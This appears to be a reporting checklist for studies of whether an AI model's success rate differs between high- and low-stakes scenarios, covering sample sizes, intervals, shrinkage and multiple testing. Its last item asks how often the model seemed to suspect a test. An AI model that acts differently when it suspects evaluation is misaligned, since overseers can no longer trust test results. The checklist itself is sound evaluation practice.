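- The definition of high stakes, the baseline and the scale, and whether the tester fixed them before seeing the results.
- The exact system tested, including the scaffold.
- Both success rates, with the number of cases and failures behind each.
- The number of independently written base scenarios and of responses to each.
- How the tester found or wrote the cases, any weights used, and the error rates of the classifier and the graders.
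- A 95% interval for the gap that allows for repeated use of the same scenarios, using methods suited to small samples such as those Bowyer and colleagues recommend.
- The shrunken estimate, with the comparison group and the assumed or estimated spread of true gaps.
- How many models, contexts and definitions the tester tried, and the result on reserved scenarios.
- How often the model appeared to suspect a test at each level of stakes.
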